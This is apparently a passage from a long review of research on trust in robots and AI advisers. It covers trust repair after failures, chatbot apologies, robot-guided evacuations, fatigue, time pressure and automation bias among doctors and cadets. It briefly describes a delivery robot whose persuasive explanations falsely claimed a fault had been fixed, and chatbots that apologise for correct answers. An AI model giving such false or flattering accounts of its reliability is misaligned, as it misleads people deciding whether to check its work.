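Esterwood and Robert also tested whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises repair trust when a robot keeps failing, in an experiment with 240 people and a simulated robot co-worker. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that after three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Esterwood concluded that researchers need more effective strategies, and that a robot should confirm it has mastered a new task before it tries to repair a person's trust.

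The second conclusion is safer. Three mistakes in a short session are strong evidence that a robot is unreliable, so a strategy that fully restored trust would leave people trusting it too much.

Promises carry an extra risk because people can check them. *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues) studied apologies with added warnings or promises, using a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its other signals. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports from this line of research that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs. This seems fair, since the person has learned that the robot fails and that its assurances are unreliable. A warning that the fault may happen again is safer and more useful to someone deciding whether to check the robot's work.

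The timing of a repair also matters. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment with a robot guide in a simulated emergency, in which more people followed the robot if it tried to repair trust during the emergency than if it tried straight after its mistake. This may be because people forget or discount an earlier apology by the time they have to decide.

### Human and robot partners after the same failure

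Kox and colleagues found no difference in how readily people forgave human and robot partners for a mistake. Similarly, participants in the X-ray experiment by Rieger and colleagues forgave an AI and human advisers to about the same degree. If people expected machines to be perfect, they should have found the machines' mistakes harder to forgive.

Guo's (2026) master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, found a difference in the opposite direction. Participants built block structures with guidance from either a human, who was secretly working with the experimenter, or a robot with a human-like face. The teammate made a mistake, then apologised, explained and promised to do better. Participants trusted the human more at first, but their trust in the human fell further, and only trust in the robot returned to its starting level.

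Part of the sharper fall may reflect the human's higher starting point. Everyone also received the same repair, so Guo's results don't show how much of the recovery the repair caused. The more useful result is that the parts of trust recovered unevenly, which an average score would have hidden. By the end, the gap between the robot and the human had narrowed in perceived benevolence but widened again in people's willingness to rely on the robot.

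Making a robot more human-like doesn't reliably help it repair trust. In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people rated a human-like robot's integrity lower than a machine-like robot's when both gave the same apology, denial or promise. Promises also made the human-like robot seem less benevolent.

### Apologies from language models

Chatbots apologise readily when a user objects to an answer. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between pairs of apologies for three kinds of chatbot mistake. In the stories, a chatbot steered a woman who liked problem-solving towards nursing or teaching, cited an article that didn't exist, or gave the wrong time for a reservation. The apologies were rote, explanatory or empathic. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one described how the mistake happened, and an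 empathic one focused on the harm and on regret.

People generally preferred explanations, but after the biased career advice they favoured empathy. They had no clear preference after the invented citation, although they regarded it as a serious error.

These preferences don't show that an apology would restore reliance. Participants judged a fictional user's conversation and had nothing at stake. In every comparison, the chatbot corrected its mistake after apologising and the user was satisfied, so participants were choosing between ways of introducing a successful correction. The researchers also wrote the apologies. A real model's explanation of its error may be no more accurate than its original answer, and users usually can't check it.

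An apology doesn't show that the first answer was wrong, because chatbots may also apologise for right answers. Suppose that, when a user objects, a chatbot apologises for 90% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones. An apology then multiplies the odds that the answer was wrong by only 1.5. A user who suspects that a citation is invented learns much more by searching for the article, and should check the next citation too, however well the chatbot apologised.

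### Restored trust and warranted trust

Most of these experiments count a rise in trust as success. But in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a dissertation on how trust between people and AI breaks down, Kox (2025) argues that the aim should be calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. By that standard, whether a repair helps depends on whether the error left people trusting the system too little or too much for its reliability.

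Suppose an X-ray program is right 80% of the time and a doctor believes it is right 90% of the time. The doctor sees it make a mistake and lowers the estimate to 80%, which is correct. An apology that raises the estimate back to 90% would make the doctor trust the program too much. If the mistake had lowered the estimate to 60%, the same apology could raise it to the correct 80%, but only by luck, because the apology contains no information about how often the program is right.

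*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) lets us compare the effects of what a robot says after a failure with the effects of how well it performs. In an online experiment, participants made 60 simulated hospital deliveries, and each time either sent a robot or steered one by hand. The robots succeeded 75% of the time. After each failure, a robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The researchers assumed that trust is either high or low and inferred it from participants' choices.

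| What happened | Chance that low trust became high | Chance that high trust stayed high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 21% | 100% |
| Failure, long explanation | 10% | 74% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 4% | 67% |
| Failure, short explanation | 0% | 83% |
| Failure, denial | 0% | 88% |

A successful delivery was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message after a failure, a long explanation, and successes were three times as common as failures. When someone with low trust sent a robot, there was about a 16% chance that it would succeed and restore their trust, and a 2.5% chance that it would fail and a long explanation would restore their trust. But people with low trust sent the robot only about half the time, and in the model, delivering by hand never restored trust. Some people may therefore have stayed distrustful because they saw fewer successes.

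The percentages for the messages are rough because they come from 16 people, who would have seen only about 240 failures in total even if they had sent the robot every time. The experiment had no condition in which a robot failed without giving a message, so it can't show whether any message was better than none.

More seriously, the points system calls into question whether restoring trust was the right aim. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a delivery by hand earned 30. At 75% reliability, the robot earned an average of 12.5 points per delivery, so people did better by hand. The robot would have needed to succeed more than about 87% of the time to be the better choice. People who regained trust and then sent the robot almost every time lost an average of 17.5 points per robot delivery compared with delivering by hand. They may have accepted that loss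 to avoid the work of steering, but on points alone, the people who stayed distrustful were right.

The long explanations also included claims that someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it. One example was that a member of staff had cleaned the camera, so the mistake wouldn't happen again. But the robots' success rate stayed at 75% throughout, so the most persuasive message described an improvement that did not appear in the results. Mangalindan and colleagues warn against false denials, and the same warning should apply to false reports of repairs.

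An explanation can improve calibration when it gives people true information about what to expect. In Webb and colleagues' game, the robot really had gone to help someone, so players who knew this could tell that it hadn't abandoned the mission. Likewise, if a hospital finds that a faulty camera setting led to missed lung collapses, it should tell doctors which images were affected.

### Correcting the fault

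In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's communication ratings largely recovered after it apologised for an error with its face and voice, but its competence ratings recovered only partly. Optimistic participants tended to disregard a single error whether or not the robot apologised, while pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the error corrected. The researchers recommend combining apologies with corrective action and, when the robot has given wrong information, with evidence that users can check.

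*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence after repeated failures, and found that compensation did the most to raise trust and willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation doesn't make the next failure less likely, as a correction would, but it can reduce the resulting loss, which words alone can't. If people can count on compensation, relying on the robot becomes more reasonable even though it is no more reliable. This holds for a late parcel, but no compensation for a fatal misdiagnosis would justify relying more on the diagnostic program.

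After a real correction, trust should rise only as evidence of the fix accumulates. Suppose a program misread 10% of a certain kind of image, and the manufacturer claims to have fixed it. The unfixed program would have about a 5% chance of reading 29 such images in a row correctly, so a clean run of that length is fairly good evidence of a fix. If the fault affected only 1% of images, equally strong evidence would require a clean run of about 299. A hospital can gather evidence faster by testing the corrected program on stored images that the old version misread, together with new ones of the same kind in case the manufacturer corrected only the known examples.

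### How long a repair lasts

Webb and colleagues' game took about 20 minutes, and Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment took about an hour. Both studies show how trust recovers within one sitting, but they provide little evidence about the trust of a nurse who still remembers a missed emergency six months later. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* calls for longer trials on real sites.

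The running-count model described earlier suggests what such trials might find. Suppose a nurse has counted 10 of the program's successes and 4 of its failures, and an apology raises trust as much as three more successes would. Trust rises from 0.71 to 0.76. If the nurse then sees 180 more successes and 20 more failures, and gives each a weight of 1, trust ends at about 0.89 with or without the apology. The apology would then make a lasting difference mainly if it kept the nurse using the program long enough to see those results, or if the nurse never learned whether the program's later warnings were correct.

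## Experiments on time pressure, fatigue and danger

Most of the experiments so far tested rested people who had enough time and were in no danger. An emergency doctor near the end of a night shift may be rushed, overloaded, tired and afraid of missing something fatal. People call all of this stress, but each part can change reliance in its own way:

- Time pressure leaves less time to check a source, so a person may accept its answer or fall back on their own first impression.
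- Workload divides attention. A nurse with eight patients may trust a warning system no more than usual, but be too busy to notice what it has missed.
- Fatigue makes it harder to stay alert and to judge one's own accuracy, so a tired person may check an answer and still be wrongly sure of it.
- Perceived threat, the sense that one could come to harm, may make a person want someone or something to follow. It may also make them demand better evidence.

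All four belong to the situational layer of Hoff and Bashir's model.

### A robot in a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had already guided them badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. The volunteers, mostly students, didn't know what the study was about. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led them to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

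While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing with its arms to an exit at the back of the building, not to the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it guide badly. Smaller follow-up tests added 16 people, for a total of 42. In some of these tests, the robot stopped moving before the emergency, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, during the emergency, it directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit, which implies that 11 of the 16 in the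 follow-up tests followed it.

Only 13 people saw the robot fail before the main test. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it fail, the chance that all 13 would follow it is about 1 in 18.

### Why people followed the robot

The researchers were surprised, because people in their earlier simulations had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. They suggested that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may make people trust a faulty robot more, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it. But everyone in the staged fire saw smoke, so the experiment can't show that danger caused them to follow the robot. Comparing it with the earlier simulations can't show this either, because they differed from it in much more than danger.

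The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. Participants may have known they weren't in danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. As young students, they may also have been unusually trusting of technology.

People also had some reason to follow the robot. The corridor they had come in by was full of smoke, and a robot built for evacuations might have information about where the fire was. In the running-count model, one failure also need not lower a high expectation much. Heading for a dark, blocked room is much harder to defend, because people could see the problem themselves. Errors during the emergency were the only thing the researchers found that stopped people from following the robot.

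### Later evacuations

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a later virtual experiment in which a robot guided participants to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, before an emergency began. Then either a robot led them all the way to an exit, or robots standing along the route pointed the way. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

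| What participants saw | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

When a robot led and there was no crowd, an earlier mistake made people 15 percentage points less likely to follow. The crowd made them 30 points less likely to follow even without a mistake. People therefore used several kinds of evidence, while the volunteers in the staged fire had little besides the robot and their memory of the building to guide them.

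The robot in the staged fire also pointed, yet everyone in the main experiment followed it. People probably didn't misread the virtual robots' gestures, because Wagner reports that people understood a robot's directions about equally well in simulations, on video and in person. His laboratory has tried to confirm its simulation findings in physical experiments, with what he calls mixed results.

*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) again found a high rate of following with a physical robot. The researchers triggered a smoke alarm without warning, and about 95% of participants followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The experiment, with 112 people, compared individuals with groups and two approaches to robot design, so it is better evidence of people's willingness to follow a robot than of whether they overlook an earlier failure. In another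 research group's trial, which Wagner also describes, only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, 2020) found in a simulation that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd, even after the robot had made mistakes. Like the apologies in the previous section, explanations improve calibration only if the robot deserves more trust than people were giving it.

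### Whether staged danger resembles real danger

Wagner argues that results from calm laboratories may not apply to emergencies, because the body's fight-or-flight response begins only when people believe they may be in danger. Researchers have difficulty creating that belief safely because participants know they are in an experiment, an ethics board has to approve the deception, and word of a fake fire can spread through a university within days.

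*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes, however, that people in real evacuations tend to form crowds and follow them in a calm, orderly way. If so, participants' calm in a staged fire may be fairly realistic, but the lack of a crowd to follow is less so.

People in real buildings also tend to stay put when an alarm sounds, and some ignore a nearby exit in favour of the entrance they know. Six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993, some people were still at their desks. Volunteers who have come to a laboratory to follow instructions may be much more willing to obey a robot.

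The staged fires are good evidence that people will sometimes follow a machine that has recently failed, but we can't use them to estimate what share of real occupants would do so. Asking people afterwards wouldn't give a reliable estimate either, since Wagner found that evacuees' recorded movements often contradicted their own accounts. In the studies by Pearson and colleagues and by Fahnenstich and colleagues, described earlier, higher risk went with more trust in human advisers or relatively less in AI, so danger doesn't always shift trust towards machines.

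### Twenty-four hours awake

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied fatigue in people trained for the task. Thirty-six active-duty military personnel searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats. They stayed awake for about 24 hours without caffeine and did four sessions, starting at 7 am, 6 pm, 12:30 am and 7 am the next day.

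In three of the sessions, an automatic system circled possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each one. The system's accuracy stayed the same. Each operator did either the first or the second session without the system, while still alert. By the last session, average sleepiness had risen from about 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale.

| Sessions with the automatic system | Alert | Half past midnight | 7 am the next day |
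|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| False cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

Operators trusted the system less as the night went on, but used it in much the same way. The evidence for stable use is stronger for correct cues than for false ones. Smith and colleagues report a Bayes factor, which compares how well "change" and "no change" fit the data. For correct cues, it favoured "no change" by almost ten to one. For false cues it was 1.01, so both explanations fit about equally well. The experiment found no sign that tired operators accepted more false cues, but can't rule it out.

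Tired operators also became more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6. The chance that an operator was more confident in a randomly chosen correct detection than in a randomly chosen false alarm fell from about 75% to 70%. The change is modest, but the navy uses these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or neutralise an object.

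Fatigue may not be the only cause of the fall in trust. By the last session, operators had already used the same imperfect system twice and had more experience of its false alarms. Smith and colleagues favour fatigue because operators' ratings of their familiarity with the system didn't change. That is weak evidence, since people can learn more about a system's faults without reporting more familiarity with it.

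The experiment also can't show that the cues protected operators from fatigue, because nobody worked without them when tired. Operators who were alert found 79% of the main targets with or without the cues. In an earlier study by the same group, operators also kept up their performance overnight without cues. Smith and colleagues therefore think that expertise and practice are the more likely explanation for the sustained performance.

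### Time limits and "cognitive surrender"

In the Wharton School preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

Participants worked on seven puzzles and, in most conditions, could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Experiments 1, 2 and 3 had 359, 485 and 450 participants, respectively.

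| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers after asking | Followed wrong answers after asking | Accuracy without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 80% | 46% |
| Second, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 47% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% | 33% |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 88% | 80% | 42% |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 92% | 58% | 64% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. However, people in the first experiment who had no chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The chatbot's effect on accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People with access to it were right 32% of the time when it was set to be wrong and 71% when it was set to be right, compared with 46% for people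 without it.

On average, access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time slightly raised accuracy, from 46% to 51%. It raised confidence more, from 65% to 77%, so people became more overconfident. The experiments didn't record people's reasoning, so the results don't show whether someone stopped thinking or thought briefly and believed the chatbot. Shaw and Nave accept that it can be sensible to defer to a system more accurate than oneself.

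The time limit didn't reliably increase reliance on the chatbot, although the researchers had expected it to. People with 30 seconds asked the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for those without a limit. Both groups followed its wrong answers about equally often. The limit mainly reduced accuracy, by 14 percentage points without the chatbot and 13 with it. One possible reason reliance didn't rise is that participants had to spend some of their 30 seconds opening the chat and asking a question. A warning that appears by itself takes no time to request, so a deadline might affect reliance on it differently.

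In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas the earlier designs that made people answer first or wait mostly led them to follow fewer of both.

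Shaw and Nave tested incentives and feedback only together, so we don't know which one helped. That matters in a hospital, where doctors already have strong reasons to be right but often get no immediate feedback. Even with both incentives and feedback, people followed 58% of the wrong answers they received when they asked for help.

### Workload and acute stress

None of these experiments isolated the effect of workload. In a 1993 flight simulation by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They were poor at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but noticed them well when monitoring was their only task. This is consistent with Lee and See's account, in which workload influences whether trust leads to reliance.

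The experiments also don't isolate acute stress, the body's short-lived reaction to a threat or challenge. Psychologists can induce it by having people give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water, and confirm it by measuring heart rate or the hormone cortisol. Researchers could test its effect directly by randomly assigning people to a stressful or calm version of such a task, then recording how often they check and follow an AI's right and wrong advice.

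Rindfuss and colleagues found that physiological measurements predicted trust ratings, but they didn't set out to induce stress. All their participants also had a second task, choosing places for satellites to photograph, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the extra work. A countdown, a sleepless night and a smoky corridor may all cause acute stress, but each also changes how much time, alertness or information people have, so experiments that use them can't isolate the effect of the stress reaction.

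### When relying more on a machine is reasonable

Relying more on a machine under pressure can be reasonable, because people's own performance may suffer. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, accuracy without the chatbot fell from 47% with unlimited time to 33% with a 30-second limit. A program that was right 40% of the time would be less accurate than the average participant without the limit, but more accurate than the average participant with it. That participant should rely on the program more under the limit, without trusting it more.

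Pressure also changes when a check is worthwhile. Under the rule given earlier, if wrongly accepting an answer is 20 times as harmful as checking it, a person should check any answer they consider less than 95% likely to be right. If other patients are waiting and a check is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 80%. Fatigue also lowers the threshold if a tired person catches fewer errors. Danger raises it. If a wrong acceptance is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary check, the threshold is 99%, or 96% if the check is also four times as harmful as usual.

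This reasoning depends on the machine staying as accurate as before, but the same emergency can impair both the person and the machine. A patient in shock often has cold hands, so the oximeter may be wrong just when the doctor has least time to question it. Doctors also need to judge their own accuracy realistically, and the sonar operators' growing confidence in their false alarms suggests they may get worse at this overnight. A hospital could instead measure how accurate its doctors and X-ray program are at four in the morning, and decide in advance which results need a second reader at that hour.

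## Controlled studies with doctors, officers and other professionals

Doctors might be harder to mislead than the students and online volunteers who take part in most experiments. Their expertise could protect them by letting them find the right answer without help, or by helping them notice sooner that a source is unreliable. A doctor can have the first ability without the second. For example, a radiologist who easily spots a collapsed lung may have had little practice at estimating how often a program is wrong from its results across a series of patients.

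### Doctors and a false label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested the second ability with 223 physicians recruited online, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. Each saw 60 patients, and an AI had labelled half of them "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way. The drug worked in the first experiment but had no effect in the second.

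| | First experiment, "highly sensitive" | First experiment, "lowly sensitive" | Second experiment, "highly sensitive" | Second experiment, "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug (0 to 100) | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
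| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment choices made the AI's labels look right. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would get better. The first group would do better only because more of its patients got the drug, but someone who compared only the two groups' recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. Leaving 13 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated would mean about seven fewer recoveries.

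A physician could have found the error by comparing only the treated patients in each group, but that comparison was imprecise. With 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, the difference between their recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A physician therefore couldn't use one set of patients to rule out a real difference as large as the 19 points in the ratings, and had no decisive reason to abandon any trust they already had in the AI.

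The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because the average physician treated 11 "lowly sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which is a reasonable test of a drug. These patients were equally likely to recover with or without the drug, yet physicians rated its effectiveness for them at 47 out of 100. For "highly sensitive" patients, the average rating was close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. People make this mistake even when no AI is involved, so only the difference between the two groups' ratings reflects the effect of the labels.

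Only the first experiment measured how reliable physicians thought the AI was. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", and physicians' ratings did not predict how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, who weren't told that the labels came from an AI. Medical training therefore doesn't seem to have helped much, although nobody has tested physicians and lay people side by side on this task.

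The researchers accept that following the labels may have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these physicians whether the AI had been validated. Because the disease was invented, they also couldn't draw on the medical knowledge that usually lets a doctor question a program.

### Wrong suggestions and years of experience

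In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms for signs of cancer with help from a supposed AI system. The system suggested the wrong grade for 12 of the 40 images in the main test.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
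| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the five very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI was wrong. That is a small group, and some of the errors would have happened without the AI. When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that watched its staff use a program that was nearly always right could therefore miss how much they differed in how well they caught its mistakes.

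Experts may also say they distrust an AI and still follow its advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), radiologists and doctors from other specialties diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, while the other doctors did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate under either label, so the radiologists' scepticism about AI did little to protect them.

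Less expert doctors can gain more from good advice. A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave doctors only correct advice. Those who weren't radiologists benefited considerably when the AI also marked the relevant part of the image.

In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing what they thought was an AI's opinion. On everyday cases, a correct opinion raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. On other cases, a wrong opinion lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by almost 6.

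If those effects held for all cases, an AI would make these doctors more accurate overall as long as it was right more than about 65% of the time. At 90%, the average gain would be about 9 points. But even with an average gain, the AI would harm some patients, and a doctor who has become more confident in a wrong diagnosis is less likely to send the patient to a specialist.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a comparison in which primary care physicians and medical students did the same diagnostic task. The students deferred more to wrong AI advice. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence. This would help explain why fluent explanations misled so many of the volunteers described earlier.

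### Faulty advice from a language model

Training doctors about AI might protect them better than general experience does, but in one trial, trained doctors still scored lower when the AI's suggestions contained errors. The newsletter AI-Rx describes the 2025 trial, in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. The physicians then diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received error-free suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. The researchers reported average scores of about 85% with the error-free suggestions and 73% with the faulty ones.

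AI-Rx concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias. The trial does show that trained doctors can still be misled, but all 44 had the training, so it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by faulty suggestions from the benefit of good ones. If these doctors would have scored 80% alone, the faulty suggestions lowered scores by 7 points and the good ones raised them by 5. If they would have scored 73%, the faulty suggestions did no harm on average, and the whole gap between the groups came from the good ones.

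An earlier trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2024, did include such a group. According to Digitalrosh's *Doctors 74; Doctors+AI*, the median score of 50 physicians was 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored about 90%. The doctors may have ignored a much better source, but they had to question the model themselves, so they didn't necessarily see the answers that earned it that score. The scoring also rewarded listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does consistently. Both the models and doctors' use of them have changed a great deal since 2024.

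### Sound advice that doctors discount

An experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gives clearer evidence that experts can underuse good advice. Radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Compared with what Bayes' rule requires, the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and treated it as independent of what they had already seen.

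These two errors push estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a collapsed lung at 20%, and the program then flags one. If the flag is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, the chance should rise to 69%. A radiologist who treats the ratio as 3 will stop at 43%, which is too low. But the program may have flagged the image mostly because of the same faint line that led the radiologist to say 20%. The ratio might then be only 1.5, which would raise the chance to 27%, so 43% would be too high. Telling radiologists to trust the program more would fix the first case but make the second worse.

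Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together. That advice depends on the cases being of the same kinds as in the experiment, and it leaves open who would notice when the AI's accuracy changed.

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that a program can outperform doctors only by disagreeing with them, yet doctors don't know how to use a prediction that contradicts their own judgement. Doctors find agreement much easier to accept. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians who agreed with AI information most often used it to confirm a plan they already had, and less often adopted a plan from the AI. One clinician felt reassured on learning that most colleagues had also decided against giving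 fluids, but what doctors usually do may differ from what works best.

*Nothing works without the doctor* (2022) reports interviews with physicians after an experiment with a decision-support system. Many said they preferred to make a full assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question it. When they could no longer follow the system's reasoning, they often went back to their own judgement. Doing so protects against wrong recommendations, but it also means rejecting correct ones that the doctor can't explain.

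### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Research on military decisions has relied heavily on members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

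Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who know a little about AI would rely on it most. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

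Switching to the AI's answer doesn't always show automation bias, however, because the AI is sometimes right. The top of the scale also includes few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. A separate analysis comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. Among people who had done badly in practice, it counted how often switches corrected a mistake instead of creating one. This share rose from about 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with more.

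Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier trials where the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), a distinction the public did not make.

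The cadets were much better at the task. In untimed practice they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing does no worse by following advice that is right half the time. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice trials measure skill only roughly, and the cadets may also have tried harder.

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but in their analysis, AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice. The public survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadet survey dates from 2025.

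The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials, but these figures are probably misleading. The analysis was supposed to include only trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier trials each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice in total, and the analysis covers 1,592. It therefore seems to include trials where the AI and the person agreed. If so, someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer would count as rejecting correct advice. The figures can't show whether the cadets were also better than the public at accepting correct advice.

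The participants were also cadets, not yet officers. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the sonar study described earlier tested serving personnel, who accepted about a quarter of the system's false cues even when alert. The two tasks are too different to compare the rates, but military experience doesn't make people immune to automation bias. Paul Lushenko's research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that military participants trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These attitudes don't show what an officer would do when a system marks a target. The national security professionals in Logg's forecasting experiment had the opposite problem to automation bias, because they discounted useful advice from both people and algorithms.

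### An operator in a replica control room

Experts in many fields have no answer key. Power grid operators plan for the loss of a line or transformer, and several plans may keep the lights on. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, developed a way to study reliance in such work. An operator solves the same simulated problems with and without a program's recommendations. The researchers record:

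- how long each solution takes, how much it changes the grid and whether any equipment remains outside its limits
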